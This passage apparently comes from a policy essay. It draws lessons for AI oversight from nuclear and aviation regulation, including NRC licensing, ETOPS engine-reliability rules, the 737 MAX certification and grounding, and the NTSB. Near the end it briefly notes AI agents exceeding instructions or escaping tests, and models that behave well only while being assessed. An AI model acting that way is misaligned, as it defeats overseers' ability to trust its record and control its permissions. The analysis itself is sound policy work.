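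The case for speed is partly sound, because slow licensing keeps people dependent on fuels that also do harm. In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring the NRC to work more efficiently. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a new TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. A quicker review may be just as careful, but accident records could not show otherwise for years.

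Faster licensing also leaves the operating limits of existing reactors in place. The loss of independence matters more for decisions like the one at Davis-Besse, where officials have to impose a large cost on a company without conclusive proof. Fixed terms and legal protection against dismissal did not keep Hanson in office, and a commissioner who can lose the job for displeasing the president has one more reason to let a plant run. An AI agency on the same model would have the same weakness, which might be worse if the government saw AI as a race it had to win.

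### Did competition make reactors less safe?

American electricity markets provide a rare test of how competition affects safety. For most of the twentieth century, state regulators set prices that let utilities recover their costs, including much of the cost of a shutdown. From the late 1990s many states opened their markets to competition, and utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied the possible effects for the NRC, drawing on the experience of other deregulated industries, and found it was too soon to tell what they would be.

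In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that stayed under price regulation. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups. Suppose annual incidents per reactor fell from 1.0 to 0.5 in the sold group and from 1.0 to 0.7 in the other. The estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2, not 0.5.

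Hausman found that safety did not worsen at the reactors that were sold and probably improved. Fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions became less common, and workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that electricity output at the same reactors rose by 10 percentage points, so any safety gains did not come from running the plants less.

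The result is less secure than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns, corrected what they saw as errors and found a much smaller effect, which lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the feared decline in plant safety under competition did not happen.

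Hausman's explanation is that safety became more profitable. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day offline costs the owner almost a full day's revenue. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day. In a competitive market, the owner bears most of that loss rather than passing it on to customers, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that lead to shutdowns. The prospect of the same loss also gave Davis-Besse's owner a strong reason to argue against a shutdown.

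Hausman points out that this depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could leave a fault unrepaired and keep earning revenue. Hausman adds that the study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

For AI, the study suggests that competition does not have to destroy safety if an outside body can impose a costly stop. A day's lost revenue at a single reactor is about as much as California's largest fine for an AI developer that breaks its own framework. But these electricity companies were competing to sell the same product from existing reactors, not racing to build a more powerful one first, and the study cannot show how they would have behaved in such a race.

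### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best-known proposal to model AI oversight on nuclear oversight came from OpenAI's leaders in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the think tank Chatham House, replied that the nuclear model would not work, partly because software is much harder to track than nuclear material. In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected more broadly that keeping a technology in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They argued that society should prepare to withstand misuse instead.

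Both objections apply mainly to controlling the spread of AI. The IAEA's inspections have a similar purpose, which is to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot order an unsafe power station to close, but national regulators such as the NRC can. The NRC is therefore the closer precedent for a rule about when an AI developer must stop. Tracking every copy of a model matters less for such a rule, because the regulator deals with a few companies that run very large data centres. The objections apply again once someone publishes or steals the model's weights.

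The NRC's rules also depend on measurement. Engineers know what pressure a vessel can withstand, and they can read the pressure on a gauge. AI developers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and cannot reliably tell whether a model has them. Most AI stop-conditions therefore resemble the judgment call at Davis-Besse more than an automatic trip.

When utilities founded INPO, the industry's structure was unusually favourable to cooperation. Each utility had its own territory, so it lost no customers by telling another how to run a plant better, and it could usually recover the cost of improvements through its prices. AI companies sell to the same customers, and what one learns about controlling a model may help a rival build a better one. INPO survived deregulation, which suggests that such a body can withstand competition once its members rely on it, but starting one among companies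 that are already racing each other may be much harder. The leading AI developers have had an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023, but it does not publish ratings of its members or penalise those that fall behind.

AI companies do not yet depend on one another's safety as much as nuclear operators do. Amodei responded to the break-in at Hugging Face much as a nuclear executive might have, but customers did not leave OpenAI over it. An accident could even benefit a rival with a better reputation. Compulsory insurance that made every developer pay part of the bill for any disaster would change that. Insurers would first need a way to price the risk, and they have few accidents to base their estimates on.

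The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is what an operator loses by stopping. Davis-Besse's owner lost a great deal of money while the plant was closed for two years, but the restarted reactor was as useful as any other of its type. Reactors don't help design their successors, so a shutdown sets back only the plant involved. An AI developer that stopped for two years would return with a model that competitors had long since overtaken.

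## Aviation: staged approval, groundings and delegated oversight

Airlines can earn wider permissions over time, whereas a reactor's operating limits change little once it reaches full power. As engines became more reliable over several decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines fly twin-engined aircraft further from an airport. Regulators have also grounded whole fleets. But the FAA relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of the certification of new aircraft, and this arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

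### Longer flights for more reliable engines

If a twin-engined aircraft loses one engine, it has to reach an airport on the other. From 1953, US rules kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Jet engines later proved much more reliable than the piston engines of the time, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engined jets straight across oceans. The FAA allowed this in steps, under rules known as ETOPS (extended operations).

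The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the history of the steps. Each step depends on the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times engines stop in the air per 1,000 hours of running. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the rate that an aircraft type's worldwide fleet must achieve before approval, and its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) sets the rate above which an airline must investigate its own fleet.

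| Maximum time from an airport | Introduced | Highest worldwide rate for approval | Airline must investigate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No fixed rate | 0.05 |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007, as a general rule | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Some steps were smaller. From 2000, for example, airlines flying over the North Pacific could go up to 207 minutes from an airport when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route.

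The longer permissions are safer in one respect, because the required engine shutdown rate falls faster than the permitted distance grows. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops during a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 1,000. If the aircraft is then two hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is 1 in 10,000, so both engines would stop on about 1 flight in 10 million. At a rate of 0.02 and three hours from an airport, this falls to about 1 in 42 million, and at 0.01 and four hours it falls to 1 in 125 million.

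These figures assume that the engines fail independently, but a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both could cause both to fail. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost their oil because mechanics had left out the same seals on each. The crew restarted one engine and landed. The FAA now tells airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines in one visit. If they cannot, they must take extra precautions and check the work before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

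An aircraft type normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA judges its shutdown rate, which is enough to tell a good engine from a mediocre one. In that period, an engine with a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would shut down about five times, and one with a rate of 0.05 would shut down 12 or 13 times. The chance that the worse engine would shut down five times or fewer, and so appear to qualify for 180-minute approval, is about 1.5 percent. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities rarely have nearly this many observations.

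Airlines must also qualify. In the standard process, an airline needs a year's experience with the aircraft before it can fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that distance before it can fly 180. But the FAA has approved most later applicants through a faster process, in which an airline can use simulations or experience with similar aircraft in place of those years.

In 1994 the FAA set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval on the day of its certification, without prior service experience (Federal Register, 2003). Under this route, now called early ETOPS, the manufacturer must show that it has removed the faults that caused shutdowns in its earlier aircraft. It must also fly the longest permitted diversions on one engine, take a tested engine apart to inspect it, and report problems to the FAA during development and early service. This is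 closer to how companies test AI models before release, but it depends on knowing in detail how earlier designs failed.

### When the shutdown rate is too high

An airline whose in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate exceeds the limit has 30 days to send the FAA its findings on the cause. The FAA says it will not revoke an approval "solely because of a high IFSD rate", since the fault may lie in the engine's design. If the airline's own maintenance or operations are to blame, the FAA may reduce how far from an airport the airline can fly.

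This leniency makes sense for small fleets, where bad luck alone could trigger an automatic stop. Four twin-engined aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 32,000 engine-hours, so a single engine shutdown gives the airline a rate of 0.031 per 1,000 engine-hours, just above the limit for 180-minute flights.

The FAA can be stricter when the worldwide rate is too high. It first asks the manufacturers how they are addressing the problem, and can then withdraw the approval through an airworthiness directive, which is legally binding. The rule for an individual aircraft is stricter still. After an engine shutdown, the aircraft must not make another extended flight until the airline has taken corrective action.

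ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit. Engines might have improved a good deal anyway, but the rules gave competing manufacturers a reason to meet the standard, because airlines with more reliable engines could fly more direct routes. AI rules might have a similar effect if developers could earn wider access by showing a low failure rate, provided that someone outside the company counted the failures.

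### The 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo

Competition had the opposite effect on the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet that burned much less fuel. In 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but that summer it chose the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

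The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the change seem minor. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

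The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the MCAS software contributed to two crashes. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out which switches would disable the system. That flight's captain reported some of the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

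### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner. Its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme lets selected employees of a manufacturer, who remain on the manufacturer's payroll, approve work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its ODA unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to this unit early in the MAX project, and had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016.

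FAA engineers did not fully understand how MCAS worked. During flight testing Boeing made the software much more powerful but did not properly update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. In an earlier simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

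The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's engineering and management, but it also called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and a result of regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General was more restrained but found similar problems. Its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that, even after reforms, it was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

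Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If so, the rules themselves had failed, as the committee argued. The FAA could not have stopped the MAX over a danger it did not know about, whatever powers it had.

Some delegation is probably unavoidable for AI too, because the developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Boeing's staff had a legal duty to the FAA, whereas AI developers judge themselves under company policies with no such duty. The MAX case suggests that a legal duty is too weak if the company still controls the assessor's pay and career. An AI regulator that relied on company staff would need to hear from them directly, protect them from retaliation and repeat some of their tests.

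### The estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS or ground the MAX. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of the estimate only at a House hearing a year later.

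The estimate of fifteen crashes assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years. If the risk is spread evenly, that is one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were in service that winter, so the estimate implied roughly a 1 percent chance of another crash within five months. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let Davis-Besse run for a few more weeks.

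The estimate also assumed that about 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a fault. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, the five-month risk would rise from 1 percent to about 40 percent. The FAA's estimate was very uncertain, yet its procedures did not require it to ground the aircraft when a plausible change in one assumption made the risk unacceptable. An AI developer estimating how often its safeguards will fail faces the same difficulty, usually with even less data.

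### Who grounded the MAX, and when

Other countries' regulators acted before the FAA after the second crash:

| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| Sunday 10 | The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed |
| Monday 11 | China grounded the MAX, followed by Indonesia; the FAA said the aircraft was still airworthy |
| Tuesday 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union grounded it or closed their airspace to it; the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding |
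| Wednesday 13 | Canada grounded it, followed a few hours later by the United States |

The regulators disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. China and the European Union grounded the MAX because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar ways within five months. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes and grounded the MAX once satellite tracking and wreckage from the site provided some.

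The early groundings might not have been purely about safety. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. But it also had nearly 100 MAX aircraft, more than any other country except perhaps the United States, and its airlines bore the cost of grounding them. No MAX crashed during the three days the FAA held out, so there is no evidence that the other regulators prevented an accident. They did make the FAA's position much harder to maintain, since it was soon almost alone in letting the aircraft fly.

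Having several independent regulators is a useful safeguard when one of them is close to the manufacturer. It also leads to more false alarms, because any one of them can ground an aircraft in its own country.

The grounding stopped airlines from flying the MAX, but Boeing kept building it. Boeing reduced production in April 2019 and did not suspend it until January 2020, by which time it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage. An AI developer that withholds a model can likewise keep training its successor.

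### What Boeing had to do to get the MAX back

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, NBC San Diego reported. In November 2020 the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again on several conditions:

- MCAS had to compare both sensors, activate only once for each event and never overpower the pilots.
- Airlines had to install the new software, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft.
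- Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

These conditions corrected the known fault, and an outsider could check most of them. The FAA also stopped delegating the final inspection of each new MAX to Boeing. Regulators outside the United States made their own decisions. The European Union reviewed the flight controls independently and cleared the aircraft in January 2021 with some extra requirements. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

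Boeing may still have influenced the evidence. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report, based largely on whistleblowers' accounts, found that the company had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. Even so, a company waiting for a stop to be lifted should not prepare the people who take the test.

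### A limit on how many aircraft Boeing could build

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let airlines return them to service after inspection. The first ones flew again about three weeks later.

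The FAA then barred Boeing from producing more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, a less usual step. Boeing could keep building and selling aircraft, but it could not exceed the cap until it satisfied the regulator about the quality of its work. At first the cap had little direct effect, because quality problems and a strike kept output below 38 a month until about the middle of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October and to 47 in May 2026.

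By July 2026 Boeing was already studying further increases, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that the company wants to reach 52 a month in 2027. Boeing has set up another 737 assembly line to help it reach that rate. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the company had passed one regulatory check but still needed to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production.

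The FAA has also been cautious in restoring Boeing's delegated powers. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it again let the company issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA had taken that power away for the MAX in 2019.

A production cap gives a regulator an option between doing nothing and stopping production entirely. It also gives the company a continuing reason to improve, since raising the cap from 38 aircraft a month to 52 would allow it to build 168 more a year. The proposed caps on AI research computing would work similarly, but finished aircraft are much easier to count than capabilities research. Another difference is that Boeing has only one large competitor, Airbus, which could not quickly build enough aircraft to take all of Boeing's customers.

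### Washington: thousands of warnings and no trigger

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying a route that passed close to the approach to one of the runways.

The FAA had plenty of warning. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. That is about 13 times a day. The count includes aircraft up to about a nautical mile apart, so most of the encounters were not near-collisions. But in 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

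The data came from a voluntary reporting system that, according to the NTSB's chair, the FAA "could have used any time". A near-miss at the same place in 2013 had already led to a working group, which recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither (Claims Journal, *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington*, 2026).

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted on it in time. In its formal finding on the cause, the NTSB also listed the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review such routes regularly.

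No rule set how many close encounters near Washington were too many, or who had to respond and by when. The FAA faced no deadline like the 30 days an airline has to explain too many engine shutdowns. Thousands of encounters without a collision could also look like evidence that pilots and controllers were managing the risk, and moving a helicopter route near the capital had drawbacks for the military and police who used it. The FAA closed part of the route only after the crash and an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

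The incident logs that METR wants AI companies to keep could go unused in the same way unless a rule sets what rate or severity of incidents triggers a review or a stop.

### Why the investigator is not the regulator

The NTSB blamed the FAA for the Washington collision, a conclusion the FAA might have found it difficult to reach about itself. Congress removed the board from the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department, in 1974 because it reasoned that a thorough investigation may have to criticise the government's own rules and officials, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is fully independent of them.

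*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the National Transportation Safety Board's job as establishing the facts and probable cause of accidents. The board does not decide who should pay or go to prison, and US law keeps its conclusions on the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes. The board can take control of wreckage and issue subpoenas, so it can obtain evidence without a company's permission.

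The drawback of separating the NTSB from the FAA is that the NTSB can only recommend changes. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the FAA, but it may refuse them. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, and six months later its chair publicly pressed for action on those still open (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). A regulator that investigated accidents itself could act on its findings immediately, but it might avoid findings that would embarrass it.

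AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A public investigator would need the legal power to preserve logs, model weights and internal messages as soon as an accident happened. It would also need to be separate from any agency that had approved the model.

### Do airlines cut corners when money is short?

If competition reduces profits, airlines may spend less on maintenance, training and newer aircraft. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this by comparing the yearly accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the year before. Using the earlier year's margin avoids counting the cost of an accident as one of its causes. Rose also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan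 routes, and changes over time.

A 7.6 percentage point higher operating margin was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The main estimate is only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-term average. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects some airlines having managers who were good at both safety and making money.

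The link was strongest for small airlines, where the same increase in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines, possibly because the FAA watches them more closely, which leaves them less freedom to cut safety spending. But the estimates were too imprecise to be certain that the groups differed.

Rose's accident data also showed no increase in risk after the United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978. This agrees with Hausman's study of nuclear plants, but both findings are limited because neither industry was racing to build a new product first. The MAX is a better example of such a race. For AI, Rose's study suggests that a regulator should look closely at developers that are short of money, even if their models are not the most capable.

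### Proposals to copy aviation, and their critics

Several researchers have suggested borrowing from aviation. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures. In a 2020 paper for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt examined how the aviation industry was adopting AI and found little sign of a race to the bottom on safety. Companies had been slow to use AI where a failure could cause a crash, partly because regulators were strict.

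Critics point out that an aircraft has a much narrower purpose than a general AI model. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, argued in 2023 that developers must define where and how people will use a system before they can properly assess its hazards. Engineers know what speeds, altitudes and weather an airliner must handle. But users can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so certifying the model as safe in general would mean very little.

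This is a strong objection to certifying whole models, but a weaker one to approvals modelled on ETOPS, which clears a particular aircraft and engine for a particular airline and distance. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for a specific use. For instance, a company might first let an agent work for an hour without human review, then for a day if the rate of unauthorised actions stayed below a set limit.

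The pace of AI development is harder to deal with. The MAX took almost six years to go from launch to certification, and the 737 family had by then been in service for half a century. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in a little over two months. A requirement for a year's service at each step would outlast several generations of models, so AI developers would have to collect evidence much faster. They could run thousands of copies at once, but they would learn little about harms that take months to appear.

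A 20-month grounding would also damage an AI developer far more than it damaged Boeing. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but airlines still wanted the aircraft afterwards because Airbus had a waiting list of several years. AI customers can change suppliers much more easily.

Aviation safety also depends on frequent small failures that warn of larger ones. AI has some such failures, such as agents exceeding their instructions or escaping from tests, and a regulator could count them. But there may be no similar warning before a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A good record may also be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine, because a model that recognises that it is being assessed might behave well only until it is given wider permissions.
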